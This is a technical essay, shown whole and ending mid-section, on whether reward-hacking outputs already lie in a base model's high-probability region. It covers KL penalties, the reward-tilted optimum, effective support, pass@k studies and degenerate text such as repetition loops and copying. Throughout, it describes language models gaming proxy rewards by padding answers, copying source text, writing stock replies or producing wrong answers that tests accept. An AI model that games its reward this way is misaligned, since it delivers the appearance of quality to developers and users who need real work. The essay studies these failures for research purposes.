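# Whether reward-hacking outputs already lie in a base model's high-probability region

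## The KL penalty and the usual account of reward hacking

Reward hacking is a failure of training in which a model raises its score with outputs that its designers would call poor. It is a persistent problem in reinforcement learning, the stage of language-model training in which a model produces answers, a scorer grades them, and an update makes the well-graded answers more probable. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which grows as the trained model drifts from the model it started as. The penalty makes most sense if the starting model would almost never write the bad, high-scoring outputs. That is true of some of them, but a model may also pad its answers, copy its source text or write code that only just satisfies the tests before reinforcement learning begins, and then it need not drift far to do so all the time.

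### The models and the scorers

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of documents. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Given a prompt x, it produces an output y with probability π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, such a rule for choosing outputs is called a policy.

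Before reinforcement learning, most developers put the pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers. So the reference policy (written π0), the frozen model from which the KL penalty measures drift, is often not a base model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on summaries of Reddit posts and used the result as both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference. A year earlier, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had used a pretrained GPT-2 as the reference for their main summarizers. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is now most often an instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. The choice of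 reference matters because fine-tuning can introduce or remove an exploit, and the penalty measures drift only from the reference, even when that isn't the base model.

Hacking gets in through the scorer. Designers want some quality, the true reward, which they cannot compute, so they train on a stand-in, the proxy reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguish three stand-ins:

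- A reward model is a second network that learns from human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 64,000 of them, and their reward model predicted which of two summaries a labeler would prefer.
- An LLM judge is another language model, with a prompt that describes the grading criteria and perhaps gives the right answer.
- Automatic tests compare a final answer with a known solution, or run the code in an answer and check what it does.

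The reward signals used in training all contain errors. A reward model can be wrong about text unlike its training data, a judge may score an answer too highly because of its formatting, and a test suite passes any program that handles the cases it tests, even if the program fails on others.

Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether the reference policy can hack. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a score a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a "base policy", which for language models means the reference policy, not necessarily a base model. Hacking then occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy, so the reference policy itself cannot hack. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), which studies automatic tests, counts every accepted but incorrect response as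 a hack, so the reference policy may hack routinely. Asking whether exploits already lie in the reference policy requires a definition that applies to single outputs. Reward hacking will therefore mean gaining proxy reward through outputs that are poor by the true reward, whether before or after training.

### The objective and its optimum

With a KL penalty, training seeks the policy π that maximizes

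J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

Here r is the proxy reward, the expectation runs over prompts and over the outputs of π, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

KL(π ‖ π0) = E[ln π(y|x) − ln π0(y|x)], again over the outputs of π.

The KL divergence is computed by sampling outputs from the trained policy, taking the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under that policy than under the reference, and averaging the results. It is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so if every output the trained policy produces is twice as probable as it was under the reference, the divergence is 0.69 nats. Because the average is over the trained policy's own outputs, the penalty is large when the policy writes things the reference hardly ever wrote, and small when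 it only stops writing something.

This objective has an exact best solution, which Ziegler and colleagues gave in 2019:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls the result the reward-tilted reference, and "tilted optimum" is a shorter name for it. Each output's probability under π0 is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, then renormalized, so an output with zero probability stays at zero. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the same result for any two outputs, whose odds at the optimum equal their old odds times exp(score gap/β). So a worse output with a higher proxy score becomes more likely relative to a better one, and by the same factor whether it was common or rare under the reference.

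Only the ratio r/β matters, so a value of β can't be interpreted without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have variance 1 on the reference's outputs, then used β = 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For two other tasks they varied β during training to hold the divergence near 6 and 10 nats. Notation also differs between papers. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) weights the reward by 1 − β, so its β must be converted to β/(1 − β) before it is compared with other values. Real runs may also not reach the optimum. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that a standard run of two million sampled continuations ended significantly short of it, though longer training largely closed the gap.

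### Hacking as movement to unfamiliar text

In the usual account of reward hacking, a reward model is fairly accurate on text like its training data, which commonly include many outputs of the reference policy. Optimization moves the policy towards whatever text scores highest. Eventually the policy reaches text unlike anything in the training data, where the reward model is extrapolating and scores some outputs much too high, and the policy learns to produce those outputs. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues write that it keeps the policy from producing "outputs that are too different from those that the reward model has seen" in training.

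Stiennon and colleagues found good evidence for the usual account. They trained a series of policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. One of the over-optimized policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference model. Its summaries were shorter than 48 tokens, so this is more than five nats per token, and the reference model would in practice never have generated them.

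*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, a policy trained with the KL penalty did much better than one trained without it. After fine-tuning made the reward model deliberately pessimistic, training no longer needed the penalty. We would expect this if the errors that mattered were in unfamiliar text.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version of the account. If proxy and true reward correlate on the reference's own behaviour, then optimizing the proxy minus a suitable penalty guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and a stronger correlation requires less penalty. Their results favour χ² divergence over KL. But correlation is an average, so a score can track quality well across the reference's outputs and still badly overrate one in fifty of them.

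The same account helps explain why many developers now omit the KL penalty. If hacking comes mainly from learned reward models, training on scores from automatic tests should need less protection against it. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, replaces the reward model with a check of the final answer. It also drops the KL term, on the ground that reasoning models have to move far from their starting point anyway. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty either. He also reports that, as of 2026, a KL penalty to a reference model is still the most popular form of control when the reward comes from human feedback.

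### Hacking with familiar text

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1. The reference policy usually gives answers that deserve 0.5 and receive it, but 2% of the time it gives a fluent, empty stock reply that the judge scores at 1. If β is 0.1, the score gap of 0.5 means the tilt multiplies the odds of the stock reply by exp(5), about 148, which raises its probability at the optimum to about 75%. The trained policy writes nothing that the reference did not already write, and the judge could have scored the stock reply many times before training began. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 2.4 nats, well under the 6 and 10 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

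Ziegler and colleagues also saw something similar in practice. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the pretrained reference model opened its summary with the article's first three words 10.4% of the time. After reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, the policy did so 77.6% of the time, and its summaries consisted almost entirely of whole sentences copied from the article. Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones for 84% of articles. One explanation in the paper is that the reference model sometimes copied, its copies were accurate, and accuracy earned reward, so training reinforced copying. Labelers could also work quickly by mainly checking for copying, and quality control did not catch those who did.

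The flaw was in the labels. Unfamiliar text is a poor explanation here, because the team kept collecting labels on the policy's newest outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times. This is not a pure case of reward hacking, though, because copying also made the summaries more accurate (29 of 30 were accurate, against 6 of 30 for the reference), so the reward model partly rewarded a real improvement. Copying three opening words is also only a rough marker for copying everything, which the reference may have done far less often than 10.4% of the time.

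Automatic tests give every accepted answer the same reward, whether or not it is correct. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that, for each prompt, the share of wrong answers among accepted ones is therefore the same at the tilted optimum as under the reference, whatever the β. Suppose the reference solves a problem 20% of the time and gives a wrong answer that passes the tests 2% of the time. Training can then raise these rates towards 91% and 9%. The hack was already among the reference's outputs and becomes more frequent, but the ratio of correct answers to hacks stays at ten to one.

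Actual training can depart from the tilted optimum in either direction. Li and colleagues trained a very small transformer on one-digit multiplication, without a KL penalty, using a checker that accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted ones. Afterwards, the share was 2.5% if each wrong answer passed on only one problem, and 16% (with an uncertainty of five points) if the same wrong answer passed on all 64. With the next larger step size, the share in the all-64 condition rose by 60 points. They attribute these results to the problems sharing parameters, so that an update on one problem also changes the answers to the others. It is unclear how far this carries over to full-size models, but it is a reason not to treat the tilted optimum as a forecast.

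The penalty cannot correct such an error, because it depends only on how probable outputs are, not on how good they are. Moya and colleagues argue more generally that, with automatic tests, regularization cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers, because it uses only the policy and the verifier. That guarantee requires extra information about which accepted answers are wrong.

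### Three questions in place of one

Whether the KL penalty guards against reward hacking is therefore three questions. Is the exploit probable under the reference policy? Must training leave the reference's effective support to reach the exploit? Does the penalty stop it? Effective support here means the outputs common enough to appear within some stated number of samples.

The answers can differ, as a few changes to the judge example show. If the stock reply has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference and the scores stay the same, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives it a probability of about 0.015%, so the penalty keeps it rare. At β = 0.03, the tilt is about 17 million and the optimum gives the reply 95%, despite its rarity under the reference. Yet a run that draws a hundred thousand samples from something close to the reference would probably never produce the reply, and an update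 cannot directly reinforce an output that never appears. Such a run may well avoid the exploit for a reason that has little to do with the penalty. If the reply instead has its original 2% probability and β is 1, its probability rises only to about 3.3%. A strong enough penalty can hold down even a common exploit, but at that strength an honest answer with the same half-point advantage would gain just as little.

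## What "high probability under the base model" can mean

The claim that a model already contains an exploit can mean that the exploit has a probability above zero, that one exploiting output is more probable than any other single output, that exploiting outputs are common when counted together, or that a few thousand samples would include one. An exploit can be probable in one of these senses and very rare in another. Researchers also often call the starting model a "base model" even when it has been fine-tuned.

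### Strict support

A model's strict support for a given prompt is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. A language model computes a raw score for every next token and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every finite string of tokens. The strict support therefore includes every exploit, as well as all correct proofs and all gibberish.

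In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about strict support. Reinforcement learning that trains a model only on its own samples cannot discover a correct solution to which the starting model gives a probability of exactly zero. They acknowledge that softmax gives every solution a nonzero probability, so the theorem rules out nothing for a real model that samples from its full distribution.

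People often sample from only part of a model's distribution. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest, so any output containing a discarded token has zero probability. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. Wu and colleagues evaluated their models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Suppose an exploit must begin with a token that has 1% probability, and one other token has the remaining 99%. The temperature cuts the 1% to about 0.05%, and top-p then removes the token. The exploit would never appear in such an evaluation, but it could begin one answer in a hundred in a training run that samples at temperature 1 without truncation.

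### Single outputs and classes of outputs

Any single long output has a tiny probability. Wu and colleagues measured the uncertainty of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model in the strict sense, on the AMC23 competition problems. It averaged about 0.16 nats per token, and the answers averaged 874 tokens. That is roughly 140 nats per answer, so an ordinary answer had a probability of around 10⁻⁶¹. These answers were still within the model's reach, since it produced them. The outputs that a model usually produces make up its typical set, and almost every long output in that set is about this improbable.

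A more useful quantity is the class mass, the total probability of all the outputs that share a flaw:

π0(H|x) = Σ π0(y|x), summed over every output y in the exploit class H.

If all outputs in the class earn the same proxy reward, their total probability at the tilted optimum is the same whether the class is one output with a 2% probability under the base model or a trillion outputs whose probabilities add up to 2%.

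Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, give an example in which a model's most probable outputs are ones it almost never produces. Suppose that a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally probable good abstracts, but that each training example has a probability ε of being one of ten bad outputs instead. A model that learns this distribution perfectly gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad output a probability of ε/10. The bad outputs become the most probable ones when ε exceeds about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. At a contamination rate of one in a trillion, each bad output is more than 10¹⁷ times as probable as any good abstract, but sampling produces a bad output only about once in a trillion draws.

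The threshold depends on how many good answers there are. If we replace the 2¹⁰⁰ abstracts with 20 good translations of a short sentence, the bad outputs outrank the good ones only when ε exceeds one third. Neither case requires an error in the model. A few bad outputs can each be more probable than any good one because the total probability of a good answer is split among so many. Yoshida and colleagues also found by exact search that the mode of several real models is often an empty answer, but a mode may have far too little probability for a training run ever to sample it.

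They also describe the reverse case, in which all good 100-word stories are equally probable and each word is then misspelled with a probability of 10%. Any particular misspelled story is less probable than the clean story behind it, so the mode is free of errors. But only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the samples, about 0.003%, contain no error, so misspelled stories together have almost all the probability mass. (The paper gives the error-free fraction as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance that every word is misspelled.)

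Many plausible exploits are more like the misspellings than the ten bad outputs. If a reward model favours length, the exploit class might be all answers longer than average. No single long answer has a noticeable probability, but the class may include nearly half of the reference model's samples. That class is too broad, because some answers are long for good reason. The exploit is padding, which has less probability mass and is harder to count. Any estimate of an exploit's probability therefore depends on how the class is defined.

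### Effective support

Whether an exploit lies in the effective support depends on its class mass and the number of samples. If the class has mass p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 63% when p is 1/n and 95% when p is 3/n.

Wu and colleagues define effective support with a probability cutoff, for instance 10⁻⁴, below which they treat a solution as practically unreachable. Their definition applies the cutoff to individual outputs. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly every long answer, because long answers can have probabilities like 10⁻⁶¹. Elsewhere they apply the cutoff to the total probability of all accepted answers to a question (a class mass), which makes much more sense.

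One of their puzzle types, colouring a graph with 20 vertices, shows how much the conclusion depends on the number of samples. They compared ProRL, a small reasoning model after prolonged reinforcement learning, with the fine-tuned model it started from. ProRL solved 88% of the puzzles on the first attempt. The starting model solved none on the first attempt, 2% within eight attempts, 41% within 1,024 and 90% within 4,096. Judging by the results at 4,096 attempts, reinforcement learning seems to have greatly increased the frequency of something the starting model could already do. The results at eight attempts alone would have suggested that it created the skill.

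### The role of the prompt

All of these quantities are conditional on the prompt. A model asked to write a sorting function may almost never write code that reads the expected results from a test file. If the prompt gives the location of that file, or mentions that the tests check only three inputs, the same model may do so in one answer out of fifty. The exploit has then entered the model's effective support, even though the model hasn't changed. The KL penalty does not protect against such a hint, because it compares the trained policy and the reference on the same prompt. Anything that makes the exploit more probable under the reference also lowers the penalty on the trained policy for producing it.

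An average over prompts can hide a high probability on a few of them. An exploit with a 50% probability on 1% of prompts, and almost zero on the rest, has an average probability of about 0.5%. On the 1% where it works, the policy barely needs to change to produce it.

Even small differences in wording affect the measurements. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's starting model often gave puzzle answers in a format that the checker did not accept, such as a fraction in typesetting code. They clarified the instructions and made the checker more flexible before comparing this model with the trained one. Otherwise, some of ProRL's apparent new skill would have been just better formatting. An estimate of how often a model exploits a test is also sensitive to wording if it comes from a single prompt template.

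### Estimating support by sampling and perplexity

The most direct method is to sample many times and check. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers passes. A single batch of k answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number n for each problem, count the c that pass, and compute the chance that a random choice of k among them would include a success:

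pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), averaged over the problems.

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The same formula measures how accessible an exploit is if c counts exploits instead of correct answers.

If no sample succeeds, sampling gives only an upper limit on the probability of success. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 8,192 samples puts that probability below about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,700, with 95% confidence. Even a limit this low does not show that the penalty would keep an exploit rare. With β = 0.1 and a score advantage of 1, the tilt multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so an exploit at that limit would have a probability of 89% at the optimum.

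Perplexity avoids the need to wait for an exploit to appear. Someone takes a finished text and computes the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln π0(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)), where T is the number of tokens.

A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigned probability 1 to every token. Because perplexity averages over tokens, a text can have a perplexity close to 1 even if the model would rarely generate it. For example, if the first token of a 1,000-token text has a probability of one in a million and the other tokens are almost certain, the text's perplexity is about 1.01, but the model would start writing it only once in a million attempts.

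A small difference in perplexity can also mean a very large difference in probability when the output is long. For three Olympiad problems that only ProRL solved, Wu and colleagues report that ProRL's reasoning had a perplexity of 1.52 under the starting model and 1.32 under ProRL itself. They call such gaps modest, and infer that ProRL had amplified solutions from the starting model's low-probability tail. But a gap of 0.14 nats per token adds up to more than 900 nats over about 6,700 tokens, ProRL's average length on that benchmark. The starting model would essentially never have written those texts. It might still have reached the same solutions with different wording. Perplexity can't show whether it would have, because it measures the probability of individual outputs, not the total probability of all outputs that reach the same solution.

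### Does reinforcement learning leave the base model's support?

Most of the evidence on effective support concerns correct solutions, chiefly in mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models usually caught up and overtook them.

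In one run by Yue and colleagues, 450 training steps raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, from 10.2% to 28.3% on a held-out set of competition problems, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. With repeated sampling, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, and a version trained by another group solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a comparison on about 50 programming problems, where the starting model was instruction-tuned, it solved 19 of the 20 problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning paths are already in the base model's distribution.

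The run with Qwen2.5-7B had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't have kept the trained model within the base model's effective support. If the model did stay there, a more likely reason is that it learned only from its own samples. When the team added a weak penalty (coefficient 0.001), pass@1 was similar and pass@128 was much lower.

Their conclusion is stronger than some of their evidence supports. The perplexity analysis covers only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Coverage also did not always decline. When they compared six training algorithms, three had a pass@256 less than one point higher than the base model's on the held-out problems.

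Wu and colleagues extended the comparison to more samples and more kinds of question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it within the allotted samples, and as lost if only the starting model did. All the starting models had already undergone some fine-tuning.

| Model after reinforcement learning | Samples per question | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
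|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, first version | 8,192 in mathematics, 2,048 elsewhere | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 8,192 in mathematics, 2,048 elsewhere | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 4,096 in mathematics, 1,024 elsewhere | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 256, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumber gains for every model, but the gap is narrow for the last two. Not all of the gains are new abilities. A question that the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving per sample has a 23% chance of being solved at least once in 256 samples, so some questions would switch between solved and unsolved, in both directions, even without training.

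If training only reweights the starting model's outputs, the losses are harder to explain than the gains. Wu and colleagues show that exact reweighting by a correct-or-incorrect reward cannot lower pass@k for any k, because it raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Something else must have made correct answers rarer, and one possible cause is shared parameters, since Li and colleagues saw updates on one multiplication problem change the answers to others.

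The paper also has a theorem that limits how much probability a policy close to the starting model can give to an output in the low-probability tail. The theorem guarantees less protection from the KL penalty than it seems to. Wu and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight. If β instead denotes the penalty weight itself, the bound contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At that value, the bound is above 1 and excludes nothing unless the KL divergence is below roughly a billionth of a nat.

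The main objection to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k counts a correct answer as a success even when the reasoning is wrong. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this happens often with base models, especially when the answer is a simple number and the models get hundreds of attempts. They used another language model to check the reasoning and counted a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By the ordinary measure, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, just as Yue and colleagues had found. With the reasoning checked, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. The effect was weaker on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on a third, which has many physics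 questions.

Guessing probably doesn't explain all of the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning themselves for the hardest questions that the models still solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for five of six and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but a human check doesn't depend on the accuracy of a model acting as judge.

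In programming, where a lucky guess is much less likely, the results conflict. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept a clear lead over its starting model with up to 1,024 samples on most versions of a coding benchmark. Wu and colleagues used 2,048 samples on what appears to be the same pair of models and found that, on the benchmark's latest version, the trained model solved 83 problems and the starting model solved 84. The extra samples may have closed the gap, or the two evaluations may have differed in some other way.

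Later work mostly suggests that training can move a model beyond the base model's support under some conditions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the difficulty of doing so to problems for which the model samples no correct answers, since training then has nothing to reinforce. But *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model failed to solve in 256 attempts do become solvable during ordinary training, while others stop being solved, which hides the gain in overall pass@256. Training only on the hardest problems, those with no success in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's.

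*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) proposes that training makes individual steps reliable and then combines them into solutions that the base model did not produce. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution needs five independent steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it solves the problem 59% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar current consensus that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model can already do, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

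### From correct solutions to exploits

These results do not show that reward hacks in general already lie in the base model's support, but the dispute includes one example that does. A wrong derivation that ends in the right number earns full reward from an answer checker, and base models already produce such derivations. Yet in experiments by Wen and colleagues, training increased sound reasoning. They attribute this to sound reasoning reaching the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, and so earning most of the reward. An exploit that works every time would not have this disadvantage.

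Exploits can also be much easier to find than solutions, because one exploit may work on every prompt. At each step of a 450-step run, Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 128 problems from a training set of 2,000. That is about 460,000 samples in all, but only about 230 per problem. Suppose the correct solution to one problem has a probability of one in 10,000. If the policy never changed, the run would have about a 2% chance of ever sampling that solution, while a stock phrase with the same probability on every prompt would appear about 46 times. An update that favoured the phrase on one prompt would probably also make it more common on the others.

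With a learned reward model, the policy may not need to sample the finished exploit. An answer checker gives no reward for a solution that is almost right, so training has no signal to follow until the policy samples a fully correct one. A reward model scores every output. If it scores more emphatic answers slightly higher, training can make answers a little more emphatic, sample from the new policy, and repeat until the text is far outside anything the reference would have written. Each step stays within the current policy's effective support, even though the end point is far outside the reference's. The over-optimized summarizer of Stiennon and colleagues, 250 nats from its reference, probably got there this way.

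## Degenerate text that language models rate as probable

Repetitive, empty, copied and stock text are obvious candidates for exploits that a reference model already contains. Such text takes no skill to produce, and researchers have known since about 2019 that language models often give it a higher probability than good writing. Most of the evidence comes from work on decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into an output, and doesn't involve reward. This evidence still helps establish whether a bad output is probable as a single sequence, whether its whole class is common, or whether it becomes probable only after the model has started producing it.

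Ordinary sampling, the simplest decoding method, draws each token at random according to its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, extends each by every possible token, and again keeps only the most probable results. Greedy decoding and beam search both look for highly probable outputs, but neither is sure to find the most probable one.

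### Repetition loops

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) prompted GPT-2 Large, a base model, with the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods. They counted a continuation as looping if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Passages ending in a loop |
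|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial outputs | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Ordinary sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

A single looping passage is far more probable under the model than a passage of human writing. Over 200 tokens, a perplexity of 1.50 for the greedy passage adds up to 81 nats and a perplexity of 12.38 for human text adds up to 503, so the greedy passage is about 10¹⁸³ times as probable. Loops as a class are still uncommon in ordinary sampling, which produced them in about 11 of 5,000 passages, slightly below the rate in human text. Some of those may be harmless repetition like that in lists or song lyrics.

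Beam search loops less often than greedy decoding, which Holtzman and colleagues attribute mostly to wider beams finding shorter outputs, not better text. When the beam held 64 or more partial outputs, GPT-2 Large wrote nothing after one of their prompts. Riley and Chiang (2022) also saw repetition fall as the beam widened in German-to-English translation (*A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*).

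*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) found that 43% of n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens) in greedy continuations from a 16-layer model were repeats from within the same text, compared with 0.5% in human continuations. When the model predicted single tokens in human-written text, where no loop had begun, its top choice had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the word the human writer used. This fairly mild preference for words already used would not produce a loop unless something amplified it.

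### How a loop sustains itself

Holtzman and colleagues found that the vast majority of phrases, even random ones, become more probable with each repetition. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*, using a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They repeated each one 100 times, fed the result to the model, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

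After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. Part of this increase may not come from repetition itself, because the first copy had no text before it and almost any relevant context would make a sentence easier to predict. But the probabilities kept rising with further copies before levelling off, and they rose for random strings too. Sentences that were more probable to begin with gained probability faster and levelled off at a higher value. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, so it is especially likely to start a loop.

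Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to copy. If "I love oranges" has appeared once and the text has again reached "I love", then "oranges" is a good guess, and each further repetition is more evidence for it. Copying is useful because human writers need to repeat names and set phrases, but they rarely repeat whole sentences. In the Wikipedia data, only 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

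A hypothetical example shows how a loop's improbability can lie mostly at its start. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and each token has a probability of 0.5 in the first copy, 0.9 in the second and 0.99 after that. The first copy then has a probability of about one in 1,000, the second about 35%, and each later one about 90%. Two copies in a row occur about once in 2,900 attempts, and 20 in a row about once in 18,000. The last 18 copies make the output only about six times less probable, so producing a long loop requires little more KL divergence than producing a short one.

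The same arithmetic explains why the decoding method matters so much. If every token of a repeated sentence has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding will repeat the sentence forever, because it always picks the most probable token. Ordinary sampling reproduces all ten tokens only 0.6% of the time, and one deviation may be enough to end the loop. Sampling at a lower temperature falls between the two. If the repeating token has a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative has 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 raises the repeating token to 0.988, and the chance of picking it ten times in a row rises from 35% to 88%. Holtzman and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to 0.7 when sampling from the top 40 tokens made loops eleven times as common.

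### Loops in larger and newer models

Larger models loop less, but size doesn't remove the problem. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) compared greedy text from OPT models of different sizes. Repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and more slowly after that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal. Fine-tuning could have a larger effect. In greedy text from Llama2-7B without fine-tuning, 48% of two-word sequences were repeats. The figure was 15% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example responses, and 54% after fine-tuning on examples made from Wikipedia text.

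*Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the leading chat models had mostly stopped looping, even under greedy decoding. Reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, had not. The team tested two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, on hard science and mathematics questions. They searched the outputs for strings repeated at least 20 times and also had another language model check them. A standard repetition penalty, which is unrelated to the KL penalty and lowers the scores of already-used tokens during decoding, still left up to about 4% of outputs degenerate at low temperature. The usual advice for such models is to sample at a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7, where loops are rarer.

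*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports loops at low temperature in every reasoning model it covers. Within a family, smaller models looped more. Distilled models, which are trained to imitate a stronger model's outputs, looped far more than the models they imitated. Most models also looped more on harder competition problems. The paper proposes that loops arise from small errors in what the model has learned. If these errors are correlated over time, the model makes the same wrong choice whenever it returns to a similar point, and low-temperature decoding turns those errors into a loop. The paper reproduces this mechanism in an artificial graph task, but its evidence for real reasoning models is a similar pattern in example outputs.

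For a KL penalty, the link between looping and problem difficulty may matter most. If a reference model loops mainly on problems it cannot solve, its average loop rate will understate how often it loops on the prompts where reward is hardest to earn honestly.

Loops also remain a practical problem in small specialised models. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models to transcribe scanned documents. They used looping transcriptions as the rejected examples in preference training, which makes a rejected output less probable relative to a preferred one. This cut the rate of degenerate outputs by up to 87.6%, to 0.20% and 0.40% in the two final models.

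### Empty and very short outputs

Beam search can miss the mode, so finding it for certain requires an exact search. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduces one for translation models. The search follows one continuation at a time to its end and remembers the most probable complete output so far. Adding a token to a partial output can only lower its probability, so once a partial output is less probable than the remembered one, nothing that begins with it can be the mode, and the search abandons that branch. At each step the search tries ending the output first, so the first complete output it scores is the empty translation, which is often probable enough to eliminate most other branches.

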